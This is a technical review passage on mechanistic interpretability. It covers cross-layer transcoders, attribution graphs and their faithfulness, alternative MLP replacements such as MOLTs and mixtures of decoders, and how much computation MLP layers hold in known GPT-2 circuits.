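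Later work has extended cross-layer transcoders to open models. *CLT-Forge* (2026) presents a library for training them and reports results on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. In *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder for Qwen3-8B-Base and averaged its scores over 100 prompts.

| Model | Active features per token | Output unexplained | Next-token agreement | Completeness | Replacement |
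|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model | 88 | 11.5% | 50% | 0.80 (one prompt) | 0.61 (one prompt) |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 235 | 21.7% | – | – | – |
| GPT-2 small | 79 | – | 59% | – | – |
| GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B | – | 20–30% | – | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 360 | 27.1% | – | 0.90 | 0.62 |

The test texts and training methods differ, so small differences between rows mean little. The activation function also matters. Zhuo and colleagues kept the 360 strongest features on each token, counted across all 36 layers, so the transcoder could use more features in layers that are hard to reproduce. A JumpReLU version with 452 active features left 32.2% unexplained, and 41% of its features had stopped responding to anything. Allowing every layer exactly ten features left 27.6% unexplained, only slightly more than with the shared budget. That average hides large differences between layers, since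 the error exceeded 40% in layers 15 to 19 and was below 4% in the last layer. The shared budget reduced the error in layers 15 to 19 by less than two percentage points.

### Testing graphs by changing features

An attribution graph predicts the effect of changing a feature in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on the sum 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The graph has one set of paths for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the answer. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. But suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, even though 6 + 6 ends in 2, so the pattern may be partly coincidence.

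More systematically, they ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablation. This is good evidence that the graphs identify important connections, but part of the agreement is automatic because, with attention frozen, the direct effect of one feature on the next follows almost entirely from their vectors. The test is therefore informative mainly for longer chains of features.

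Another test made the same change in the local replacement model and the original, and compared the effects on their internal activations. One layer later, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Even with the best rescaling, this leaves $1 - 0.8^2 = 36\%$ of the squared length of the real effect unexplained. The differences grew over later layers, and the predicted sizes of the effects became much less accurate than their predicted directions. Larger transcoders predicted directions slightly less accurately, although they reconstruct the original activations better.

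These results support using the graphs to find hypotheses, but not treating each edge as an accurate prediction. In the case studies, the researchers often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values to change the answer, and they chose the range of layers with the largest effect. Such tests can confirm that a group of features moves the output in the expected direction, but they don't measure how much of the behaviour the group accounts for.

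### Where the graphs stop explaining

On some prompts, error nodes hide nearly all of the model's computation. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware, using scrambled spelling and capital letters, it refused. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show how those words led to the refusal. The transcoder's training data probably contained little text like this. This is a serious limitation for safety research, which often focuses on unusual prompts.

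Other graphs have few errors but miss the decisive step because it lies in the attention weights, which the graph takes as given. In one example, the model correctly picks (B), 1945, from three dates for the end of World War II. The graph traces the answer back to a feature that is active after "(b)", but it doesn't show how the model recognized 1945 as correct. The researchers manually found three features that seem to mark correct answers and that affect the choice when changed, but they could only guess how these features direct attention. Expanding the attention scores into pairs of features, as in the "Aunt Sally" example, partly solves this problem.

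A graph of active features also leaves out inactive features whose suppression matters. In Haiku, features for known entities suppress features that represent being unable to answer. The suppressed features don't appear in a graph for a question about Michael Jordan, so the researchers found them by comparing it with a graph for a question about an invented person, "Michael Batkin".

The features that do appear can also be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. The features became more specific as the transcoder grew. A larger transcoder can therefore make it harder to recognize one mechanism across many prompts, even though it reduces the error.

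### The right output by a different computation

Training rewards a transcoder for matching the original layer's output with few active features, but not for computing that output the same way. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) demonstrates this problem using a layer that computes the absolute value of each coordinate. Trained on random inputs, a transcoder learns the expected features, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$. But when one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, makes up 5% of the training data, the transcoder learns an extra feature for it.

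One such feature is $p\,\mathrm{ReLU}(p\cdot x - 2)$. At $p$ it correctly outputs $p$, with one active feature instead of the three in the original computation. But the original layer does not treat $p$ specially. If the first coordinate falls from 1 to 0.9, the original layer lowers only its first output, while this feature lowers all three.

The example suggests comparing Jacobians as well as outputs. At $p$, the real Jacobian is diagonal because each output depends only on its own input, whereas the memorizing feature connects each of the three outputs to all three inputs. Olah added a penalty on the difference between the Jacobians, which takes little compute to estimate as $\lVert J_{\text{MLP}}v - J_{\text{TC}}v\rVert^2$ with random vectors $v$. The memorizing feature disappeared, but some other features remained slightly distorted.

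Real transcoders also match the Jacobian poorly in places. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobians of MLP layers in Gemma 3 4B with those of their transcoders and found that most of the agreement came from features that copy single neurons. In late layers, keeping only the strongest neurons matched the original Jacobian at least as well as the whole transcoder.

Cross-layer transcoders have a further way to diverge, because their features can skip layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a hand-built network for the Boolean function

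$$(a \text{ XOR } b)\ \text{AND}\ (c \text{ XOR } d),$$

where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The inputs are 1 for true and −1 for false. The first MLP layer has four neurons:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

The network computes the answer in two steps. In the first layer, one of the first two outputs is 1 if $a$ and $b$ differ, and one of the other two is 1 if $c$ and $d$ differ. The second layer adds all four outputs and computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{sum} - 1)$, which is 1 only if both XORs are true.

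A cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 inputs without using any second-layer features. It had learned a lookup table, in which four of its first-layer features each activate on one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and write both the intermediate XOR values and the final answer. Its graph therefore has edges to the answer directly from the inputs and none from the XORs. Blocking the XOR values in the original network stops it from computing the answer, but according to the graph, blocking them should have no effect.

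With perfect reconstruction there are no error nodes, so this graph would get the maximum completeness and replacement scores despite the mistake.

The sparsity penalty encourages such shortcuts. It depends on the length of all of a feature's decoder vectors joined together, which grows more slowly than the number of layers the feature writes to. Ignoring the function that limits the penalty for large values, a feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of ten layers incurs a penalty of $\sqrt{10}\approx 3.2$, while ten separate features with the same activation, each writing to one layer, would incur a total of 10. This helps when ten layers amplify one feature, but the training objective treats a computation with several distinct steps the same way.

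How often this happens in language models is unclear. In GPT-2 small, the same research found that a cross-layer transcoder often used over three times as many features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders used similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the influence on the predicted token came from features in the first two layers. This fits the shortcut theory, but legitimate merging of repeated features would also move influence to earlier layers.

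The transcoder of Zhuo and colleagues for Qwen3-8B-Base is a partial counterexample. The number of active features per token peaked at 14.4 in layer 16, in the middle of the model, and their JumpReLU version peaked in the same layer. Shortcuts may still be common in this transcoder, since its last layer averaged fewer than one active feature of its own per token and relied on features from earlier layers for much of its output. A better test would be to find intermediate steps by changing the original model's activations, then check whether the graph contains them.

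Goodfire's results for GPT-2 small also suggest a different mechanism. Its features for comparing years often promoted late years regardless of the year in the prompt, unlike the neurons earlier research had identified for this task. But Goodfire examined features one at a time, and several together might reproduce the dependence on the prompt's year.

### Replacing a layer with a mixture of matrices

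Transcoders can also break a simple computation into a great many pieces. In Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition circuit, individual features represent facts such as "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". Such lookup features are hard to avoid with a single threshold. Suppose a feature's pre-activation is the sum of one part for each number, and call its value $h(x, y)$ for the sum $x + y$. Then

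$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4).$$

A transcoder feature for "the sum is 5" would need positive pre-activations on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Those two pre-activations have the same total as the ones on 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so at least one of the latter would also be positive, and the feature would respond to that sum too. A transcoder therefore needs to compute more specific features first and combine them in a later layer.

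Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, propose using whole matrices as the units instead. Their replacement for an MLP layer, called a MOLT, computes

$$f(x) = \sum_t g_t(x)\; U_t V_t\, x, \qquad g_t(x) = \phi(e_t\cdot x - b_t),$$

where $\phi$ is an activation function and a sparsity penalty keeps most of the gates $g_t$ at zero. Each product $U_tV_t$ is a matrix of limited rank. In the best version so far, half as many matrices have rank 512 as have rank 256, half as many have rank 256 as have rank 128, and so on down to rank 32.

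Once a MOLT's gates are frozen, a feature with activation $z_s$ and decoder vector $d_s$ contributes $z_s\, g_t\,(e'\cdot U_tV_t\,d_s)$ to a later feature with encoder vector $e'$. This has the same form as frozen attention, with $g_t$ in place of the attention weight and $U_tV_t$ in place of $W_{OV}$. A MOLT supplies only the connections between features, so the features themselves have to come from elsewhere, such as SAEs before and after the layer.

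On the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smallest MOLTs had lower error than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation, for the same number of active units. In the 18-layer model, their Jacobians were also substantially closer to the original layer's. Lindsey and colleagues explain this by rank. If $S$ is the set of active features, a transcoder's Jacobian is

$$J_{\text{TC}} = \sum_{i\in S} d_i\, e_i^{T},$$

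so its rank is at most the number of active features. The Jacobian of the original layer can have a much higher rank. If $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$ are its singular values, the highest cosine similarity that any matrix of rank $k$ can have with it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_1^2+\dots+\sigma_k^2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+\dots}}.$$

With 4,096 equal singular values and 50 active features, this limit is only 0.11. Real singular values are far from equal, which raises the limit, but a perfect match is still impossible. A MOLT's rank can be as high as the sum of the ranks of its active matrices.

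Rank can't be the whole explanation, though. A layer reduced to its $k$ strongest neurons also has a Jacobian of rank at most $k$, yet Shabalin and Piotrowski found that in late layers, this reduction matches the original at least as well as transcoders do. Olah warns against aiming for a perfect match. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also help represent other things, the Jacobian will contain small connections to those other things, which are side effects of superposition, not part of the mechanism.

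Counting active units also favours MOLTs, because each unit is a whole matrix. With the ranks above, the average matrix has rank 83, so it contains about as many parameters as 83 transcoder features. The comparison of training compute is fairer because it matches the total number of parameters, but a researcher still has to interpret a large matrix for every active unit.

So far that has been difficult. It is about as easy to interpret when a matrix is active as it is to interpret a feature. For instance, one high-rank matrix is active on full stops and another on Spanish text. It is harder to tell what each matrix does. Some connections pass through matrices that are active on common words such as "is", and in one case a "France" feature activated a "Paris" feature through a matrix that was also active on France. Lindsey and colleagues describe the work as preliminary.

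### Skip transcoders and Mixture of Decoders

A skip transcoder makes a smaller change and adds a single matrix $S$ that is active on every input:

$$y \approx \sum_i z_i\,d_i + S x.$$

The matrix $S$ handles the linear part of the layer, so the features only have to capture the rest. Path expansion still works, because $S$ is one more fixed matrix to multiply through. But $S$ also adds connections between all the features that pass through it, and these connections can be dense even when the features are sparse.

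Oldfield and colleagues use many matrices in their Mixture of Decoders. Let $h$ be a vector of hidden neurons as long as the original layer's, and let $a_n$ be the weights that a sparse gate gives to $N$ experts. The output is

$$y = \sum_n a_n\, W_n h, \qquad W_n = \mathrm{diag}(c_n)\,D.$$

The experts share the matrix $D$ and differ only in the vector $c_n$, which rescales each output coordinate. For GPT-2 small, 21,490 separate decoder matrices would need about 51 billion parameters. With the shared matrix, the whole replacement layer has 37.7 million, the same as the transcoder it is compared with. If no entry of $c_n$ is zero, $W_n$ has the same rank as $D$, because multiplying by an invertible matrix doesn't change rank. Each expert's output can therefore span as many dimensions as the original layer's, whereas the output of $k$ active transcoder features can span at most $k$.

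In four language models with up to 3 billion parameters, Mixture of Decoders preserved the models' predictions better than transcoders or skip transcoders at the same sparsity. It was competitive with them on 34 tests of whether individual units represent specific concepts or can steer the model.

For circuit analysis, though, the design has the drawback that its experts are linear in the hidden neurons $h$, not in the residual stream. The neurons still apply GELU, or SwiGLU in the Llama version, and all of them can be active at once. The layer therefore remains nonlinear in the residual stream even when the sparse gate is frozen. Keeping these activation functions may partly explain the better accuracy, since versions with ReLU were much less accurate.

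### Are ordinary MLP layers hidden mixtures of experts?

The success of these replacements could mean that ordinary MLP layers already work like mixtures. In *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM*, Boix-Adsera (2025) proposes that a mixture-of-experts layer with far fewer active neurons can closely approximate the MLP layers of trained transformers.

His theorems show that this depends on the inputs. If inputs are normally distributed with equal variance in all $d$ directions, a sparse mixture with fewer than $d/2$ active neurons can't closely approximate even the identity function, unless it has exponentially many combinations of experts. With any one set of experts active, the output depends on fewer than $d/2$ directions of the input, so information about the others is lost. If each input is instead a sum of a few vectors from a fixed list of nearly orthogonal vectors, as the theory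 of superposition assumes, one single-neuron expert per vector is enough to approximate any linear function, provided the gate selects the right experts.

Boix-Adsera tested the idea on the middle MLP layers of Pythia-70M, Pythia-410M and Gemma 3 270M. He trained ordinary MLPs and mixtures with 10,000 or 100,000 experts to imitate each layer. On real activations, the mixtures explained more of the variance than MLPs with the same number of active neurons. On Gaussian inputs with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, the mixtures had no significant advantage in Pythia-410M.

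This is good evidence that a model's activations have a sparse structure that a mixture can exploit, but it is weaker evidence about the MLP layers themselves. The theorem covers every linear function, including ones that involve no experts, and in the experiment the mixtures' advantage disappeared when the inputs changed but the layer didn't. The mixtures also had many more parameters in total than the MLPs they beat. Because each expert is a small MLP, even with a perfect fit a researcher would have to explain the activation functions inside the experts and a gate over thousands of them.

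## How much computation is left out when MLPs are black boxes

Trained replacements take a lot of computation to build and are hard to interpret, so many published circuits keep the original MLP layers and treat them as black boxes. How much computation this leaves out depends on the measure. MLP layers hold two thirds of the weights in a GPT-2 block and about 81% in a Llama 3.1 8B block, but on long texts they can do less than 15% of the arithmetic. Their share of the causal effect varies too much between tasks and layers to give as a single figure. Their share of the explanation matters most for circuit research, but the usual faithfulness score doesn't measure it.

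### Share of the weights

In GPT-2, with a residual stream of width $d$, an MLP layer has $4d$ neurons, so $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ have $4d^2$ weights each. The query, key, value and output matrices of all the heads together have $d^2$ each. Ignoring biases, the MLP layer's share of the block is

$$\frac{8d^2}{8d^2 + 4d^2} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

MLP layers hold a smaller share of the whole model's parameters, because the token embeddings have parameters too. In GPT-2 small, the embeddings make up almost a third of the 124 million parameters and the MLP layers make up 46%. Embeddings are a smaller fraction of larger models, and in GPT-3 the MLP share is 66%. *Approximating Two-Layer Feedforward Networks for Efficient Transformers* (2023) also describes the MLP share of parameters, computation and memory as increasing with model size.

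Llama 3.1 8B has a residual stream of width 4,096 and 14,336 gated neurons per layer. A gated layer has three matrices, so it has $3 \times 4{,}096 \times 14{,}336$ weights, or 176.2 million. The attention layer is smaller than GPT-2's design would make it, because 32 query heads share eight sets of keys and values. Its key and value matrices are therefore a quarter of the usual size:

$$2 \times 4{,}096^2 + 2 \times 4{,}096 \times 1{,}024 \approx 41.9 \text{ million}.$$

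The MLP has 176.2 million of the block's 218.1 million parameters, or 81%. Together, 32 such blocks and the embedding and unembedding matrices for 128,256 tokens have 8.03 billion parameters, which matches the model's published size. The MLP layers have 70% of that total.

Mixture-of-experts models have an even larger share of their weights in MLPs. Each block of Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 small MLPs, which hold 97% of the block's weights. The model runs only eight of them on each token, so it uses about 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters. Among the block's weights that act on a given token, the MLP share falls back to two thirds.

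| Model | MLP weights per block | Attention weights per block | MLP share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 4.7 million | 2.4 million | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 176.2 million | 41.9 million | 81% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, all experts | 604.0 million | 18.9 million | 97% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, active experts | 37.7 million | 18.9 million | 67% |

Huben and Morris showed that a SiLU neuron is a kind of attention head. They point out that in a model like GPT-3, the MLP layers have twice as many parameters as the attention layers, but 500 times as many heads if each neuron counts as one. Counting heads comes closer than counting parameters to measuring how many separate things a researcher would have to explain.

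### Why less than a third of GPT-2 is readable

Elhage and colleagues argued in 2021 that if MLP layers hold two thirds of a transformer's weights, a researcher who understands only the attention heads understands less than the remaining third, because many heads interact with MLP layers. A matrix such as $W_{OV}$ specifies what a head does with a direction in the residual stream, but if an MLP layer wrote that direction, the researcher also needs to know what the direction represents.

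In GPT-2 small, only the 12 heads in the first block read a residual stream that contains no MLP output. These heads hold 2.8% (1/36) of the block weights. Later heads can also read the embeddings and the outputs of earlier heads, so the share of weights that can be analyzed with the MLPs as black boxes could be between 2.8% and 33% (all the attention weights), depending on how much later heads use those inputs.

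An experiment in *Copy Suppression* (2023) suggests that later heads in GPT-2 small hardly read the embeddings at all. The researchers subtracted each token's embedding from the residual stream just after the first MLP layer added its output. The average loss over 3,000 documents fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. Later layers must get the token's identity from what the first block wrote. The matrix $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ from the path expansion, computed for a head in a later block, therefore describes a path that the model barely uses.

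This may be specific to GPT-2, which uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to convert the final vector into logits. An embedding that also serves as an output direction may be a poor input for the attention heads. Llama 3.1 8B has separate matrices, so its heads may use the embeddings more directly.

### Share of the arithmetic

Multiplying a vector by a matrix takes one multiplication per weight. On a short text, the MLP share of the arithmetic inside the blocks is therefore the same as its share of the active weights. Attention also does work that involves no weights. At position $n$, it takes the dot product of one query with $n$ keys and then averages $n$ value vectors. If the heads have a combined width of $d$, this adds about $2nd$ multiplications. For GPT-2, the MLP share becomes

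$$\frac{8d^2}{12d^2 + 2nd} = \frac{4d}{6d + n}.$$

In GPT-2 small, the MLP layer's share of the computation falls from 67% at the start of a text to 55% at position 1,024, the end of the model's context. In Llama 3.1 8B, attention takes as much computation as the MLP layer at position 16,384, and by the model's limit of 131,072 tokens, the MLP layer accounts for 14% of the computation. Qwen3-30B-A3B activates far fewer MLP weights, so its attention reaches the same amount of computation as its MLP layer at position 2,304.

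Attention requires more multiplications per token as a text gets longer, but it usually concentrates on a few positions, so most of the extra multiplications involve values that the head weights by almost zero. MLP layers do the same amount of work on every token regardless of the text's length. Their smaller share of the computation in long texts therefore doesn't mean that they matter less there.

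### Share of the causal effect

Researchers can measure how much a model depends on its MLP layers by removing some of them. He, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Transformers?*, ranked layers by how much each one changes the direction of the residual stream, deleted those that change it least, and measured average accuracy on eight tasks. MLP layers are larger than attention layers, so the table also gives the number of weights removed:

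| Model | Layers removed | Weights removed | Fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 4 MLP | 0.70 billion | 3.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 12 attention | 0.50 billion | 3.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 8 MLP | 1.41 billion | 16.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4 MLP | 0.85 billion | 1.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 8 attention | 0.84 billion | 0.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 8 MLP | 1.70 billion | 6.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 16 attention | 1.68 billion | 2.1 |

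In Llama 2 13B, removing MLP layers lowers accuracy at least three times as much as removing the same number of attention weights. In Mistral 7B, the accuracy lost per weight removed is about the same for four MLP layers as for 12 attention layers. Much of the apparent importance of Mistral's MLP layers may reflect their size.

The average also hides large differences between tasks. Removing eight of Mistral's MLP layers reduced its accuracy at choosing the most likely of four continuations from 83.2% to 33.6%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Its accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another stayed at 66.8%.

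Which layers are removed can matter even more. Tropeano and colleagues cite work by Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) in which removing four MLP layers cut Mistral's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from above 60% to below 30%. When He and colleagues removed four MLP layers from the same model, its score on that exam fell only from 62.5% to 61.7%. The most likely reason is that the two groups removed different layers, so results like these are hard to interpret without knowing which layers were removed.

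Transformers also depend on their attention layers. Llama 3 8B still performed well without eight of its 32 attention layers, but its average accuracy fell from 67.6% to 55.4% without 16 and to 38.6% without 20. In the larger GPT-2 models, *First Attentions Last* (2025) found that removing all attention layers severely damages the model, and that the first one matters far more than any later one.

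Attention layers are more redundant in larger models. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping*, found that removing half of the attention layers of Llama 3 70B lowered performance by 1.8%, while removing MLP layers was catastrophic. They attribute the redundancy of attention partly to the small size of its outputs, and found the same redundancy in models with random weights. Some of the difference between attention and MLP layers therefore seems to come from the architecture rather than from training.

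How much an MLP layer matters can also vary greatly from token to token. *More Bits Won't Fix It* (2026) zeroed the outputs of three MLP layers at a time in Google's Gemma 4 and measured the loss on 80 answers to prompts that include images. The loss with all layers intact was 0.653.

| MLP layers zeroed | Tokens | Change in loss | Answers that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–6 | Image | +0.621 | 80 of 80 |
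| 19–21 | Image | +0.044 | 49 of 80 |
| 19–21 | Text | +0.678 | 80 of 80 |
| 28–30 | Image | −0.045 | 23 of 80 |
| 40–42 | Image | +0.377 | 80 of 80 |

Layers 19 to 21 each apply the same weights and arithmetic to every token, but their effect on the loss was 15 times as large at text tokens as at image tokens. Removing layers 28 to 30 at image tokens helped slightly, though a change of that size on 80 answers could be due to chance. *PragWorld* (2025), which tests models on questions about short conversations, also found some MLP layers whose removal raised accuracy.

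Attention matters more than MLPs on some tasks. *Making Large Language Models Efficient Dense Retrievers* (2025) studied models trained to turn a text into a single vector for search. It found that attention layers are more critical for this task than for text generation, and that many MLP layers can be pruned. The researchers suggest this is because the final token's vector depends on attention to collect information from the rest of the text. They retrained the models after removing layers, which gives the remaining layers a chance to compensate. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) examined why rewording a question can change a model's answer. Of 60 changed answers, interventions on attention recovered 27 in Mistral and 24 in Qwen, while interventions on MLP layers recovered 21 and 29. Differences this small could easily reverse in another sample.

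*On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* (2026) summed the effects of all components on a model's grammatical transformations of sentences, and attributed 65% of the total to MLP layers and 35% to attention. Percentages like these describe a division of the behaviour only if the separate effects add up to the effect of removing all the components together. If an answer requires both of two components, removing either one destroys it, so each has 100% of the effect. If either component alone is enough, removing just one changes nothing, so each has 0%.

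### Indirect object identification

The best-known circuit in GPT-2 small has both problems. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) explained how the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The model prefers the right name (here "Mary") to the wrong one ("John") in 99.3% of such sentences, and the right name's logit is 3.56 higher on average.

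The circuit consists of 26 attention heads. At the second "John", several heads detect that this name has occurred before. Other heads carry that information to the end of the sentence, where it stops the "name mover" heads from attending to "John". The name movers then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on similar sentences containing three unrelated names. They left all 12 MLP layers running, and the model kept 87% of its logit difference. The circuit's 26 heads have about 5.1 million weights and the MLP layers have 56.6 million, so the explained heads had only 8% of the weights still processing the sentence.

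The connections in the diagram also include MLP layers. Wang and colleagues found these connections by path patching, which changes what one component sends to another without changing other routes. They replaced one head's output with its output on a different sentence, held all other heads fixed, and recomputed the MLP layers in between. A seemingly direct connection from a head in the first block to one in the eighth can therefore pass through seven MLP layers.

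Wang and colleagues also knocked out the MLP layers. Removing one at a time made little difference, except for the first, whose removal made the model prefer the wrong name. Removing the other 11 together lowered the logit difference by 131% of its original value, to −1.1, even though the sum of their separate effects would suggest that they play almost no part in the behaviour.

That result has two possible explanations. The later MLP layers may transform information about the names that the heads depend on. Alternatively, the heads may need only a residual stream with roughly its usual contents, and removing 11 layers gives them inputs unlike any in training. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and Wang and colleagues left the role of the MLP layers to future work.

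The first MLP layer is better understood. It converts each token into a form that later heads can use, which *Copy Suppression* calls the effective embedding. Wang and colleagues relied on this conversion to show that name movers copy names. They took a name's residual stream vector after the first MLP layer, rather than its embedding, multiplied it by the head's $W_{OV}$ matrix and then by the unembedding matrix, and checked whether the name was among the top five tokens. It was in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

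Treating the first MLP layer as a black box does little harm. The effective embedding depends only on the current token, so a table with one vector per token can replace the layer even if nobody explains its 3,072 neurons. Such a table cannot replace the later MLP layers, because their inputs depend on the whole sentence.

### Greater-than

MLP layers carry out the main computation in a second well-known circuit. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, prompted GPT-2 small with text such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which any number above 32 sensibly continues. They scored the model by the total probability of the valid two-digit years minus that of the invalid ones, and the score averaged 81.7%.

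They again used path patching, this time with sentences in which the start year ends in "01". A component that normally favours years above 32 will then favour years above 01, so the model will make more mistakes. In this way they found seven attention heads and the last four MLP layers (8 to 11). The heads attend to the start year and copy it to the end of the sentence, and the MLP layers turn it into a preference for later years. The score was 72.7%, or 89% of the original, when only the paths in this circuit carried the real start year, and −36.6% when only the paths outside it did.

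Hanna and colleagues described what each MLP layer contributes by multiplying its output by the unembedding matrix, which shows the years it promotes. Layers 9 and 10 promote the years after the start year, while layer 11 promotes roughly the first 50 of them, perhaps because few wars last longer. Layer 8 affects the output mainly through later layers. Patching its direct contribution to the logits lowered the score by 14%, compared with 39% for its contribution through the other MLP layers.

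They had less success explaining how the layers make the comparison, and offer no conclusive answer. The vectors that reach the MLP layers are ordered by start year, but removing the directions that show this order hardly affected the model, even though the order looks like a promising basis for comparing numbers. Removing all information about the year that a linear method could find in the heads' outputs only reduced the score from 81.7% to 64.7%.

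Most of the 3,072 neurons in layer 10 made almost no difference to the task. No single neuron can compare two numbers, because the correct set of years changes with the start year, but each neuron always promotes the same set and its activation only changes how strongly. The ten most important neurons sum to a rough greater-than pattern, and adding more neurons makes it sharper. This analysis identifies parts of the mechanism but doesn't explain why each neuron is active for some start years and not others.

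Dunefsky and colleagues revisited layer 10 using a transcoder. They ran 100 prompts, one for each two-digit start year, and looked for the features whose activations varied most. The top features are active for start years in a certain range and promote the years that follow. The researchers then used the fixed connections between features to trace where these features get their input. Several of the first-layer features most strongly connected to them, through a head that Hanna and colleagues had already identified, respond to two-digit numbers. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, since only 100 of the model's more than 50,000 tokens are two-digit numbers.

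This account is simpler than the one based on neurons. A few features for different ranges of years, each promoting later years, can approximate a comparison without calculating anything. To test this account, Dunefsky and colleagues kept only the features with the most variable activations and set the rest to zero, then did the same with neurons. Recovering most of the model's performance took only a handful of features but many more neurons.

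The comparison has some weak points. The 24th feature promotes all years about equally, and including it sharply reduced performance. The full transcoder also did worse than the original layer. Later results from Arora and colleagues suggest that selecting neurons by estimated effect, instead of by how much their activation varies, might have narrowed the gap.

The transcoder replaced only layer 10. Layers 8, 9 and 11 still ran as black boxes in the same test, so even this closely studied circuit has an approximate explanation for just one of its four main MLP layers.

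### Why faithfulness scores don't show the gap

If a circuit contains an MLP layer, a faithfulness test runs the original layer with all its weights, so the layer produces the right output whether or not anyone can explain how. In the extreme case, a circuit that contains the entire model is perfectly faithful but doesn't explain any of the model's computation.

Measuring the explanation would require replacing the MLP layer with a program that does only what the researcher believes the layer does. The circuit in the earlier example had a faithfulness of 0.75 (a score of 3, against 4 for the full model and 0 with everything ablated). The researcher might say that its MLP layer "promotes years after the start year". If replacing the layer with a program that does only this lowers the score to 1, faithfulness drops to 0.25. The lost 0.5 comes from things the original layer does that the explanation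 leaves out.

A program that replaced the MLPs in the greater-than circuit would have to specify how much to promote each year for each start year. A rule that promoted all later years equally would miss that the model's probabilities drop again 15 to 20 years after the start year. Researchers have come closest to fully replacing an MLP layer this way in a small network trained on modular addition.

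Attribution graphs include a version of this test, because they replace the MLP layers with features and count whatever the features don't reproduce as error. Circuits built from individual neurons keep the original neurons, so a high score means that researchers have found a small set of neurons, but they may still be unable to explain when each one is active.

A circuit can also score well on faithfulness without including every relevant attention head. Wang and colleagues tested a simpler version of their circuit, without the heads that take over when name movers fail or the heads that work against the right answer. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, compared with 0.46 for the complete circuit. The simpler circuit was therefore more faithful, but it was worse at predicting what happens when parts of the model are removed.

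### When a coarse circuit is enough

One reply is that a researcher often doesn't need to see inside an MLP layer. Wang and colleagues used their circuit of attention heads to find sentences that confuse the model. Since the circuit works by detecting a repeated name, they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names occurred twice. The model then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When they instead added a sentence about John, whose name was already repeated, the error rate was 0.4%, so the extra text alone wasn't the cause. They concede that someone could have found these sentences without the circuit, but their prediction was right and didn't require explaining the MLP layers.

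Editing a behaviour doesn't require one either. Suppose an MLP layer has the hidden vector $h$ on some prompt and writes $y = W_{\text{out}}h$, and a researcher would like it to write $y^*$ instead. Changing the output matrix to

$$W' = W_{\text{out}} + \frac{(y^* - y)\,h^T}{h^T h}$$

does exactly this, since $W'h = y + (y^* - y) = y^*$. The researcher only has to record $h$, not understand it.

Side effects are harder to foresee. On another prompt, with hidden vector $h_2$, the edit changes the output by

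$$(y^* - y)\,\frac{h^T h_2}{h^T h}.$$

If the two hidden vectors are at right angles, the edit doesn't affect the second prompt. If $h_2$ has the same length as $h$ and a cosine similarity of 0.5 with it, half of the edit applies to the second prompt too. Running the model shows the effect on any given prompt, but predicting it for untested prompts requires knowing what activates the neurons that make up $h$.

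Coarse circuits are therefore adequate for finding where in a model something happens, and for changes that researchers can test on the inputs they care about. They are much less useful for predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. Hanna and colleagues tested their greater-than circuit on sentences of the form "The war lasted from the year 7YY BC to the year 7", where YY stands for two digits and the second year should be the smaller number. GPT-2 small used the same circuit and wrongly predicted larger numbers. On "17YY is smaller than 17", where the circuit would have given a right answer, the model relied on other components and repeated YY. Researchers can't tell in advance from a diagram with four unexplained MLP layers which of these prompts will activate the circuit. The diagram also doesn't show whether the layers compare numbers in any general sense or have memorized which years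 follow which.

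## A full explanation of one MLP layer: modular addition

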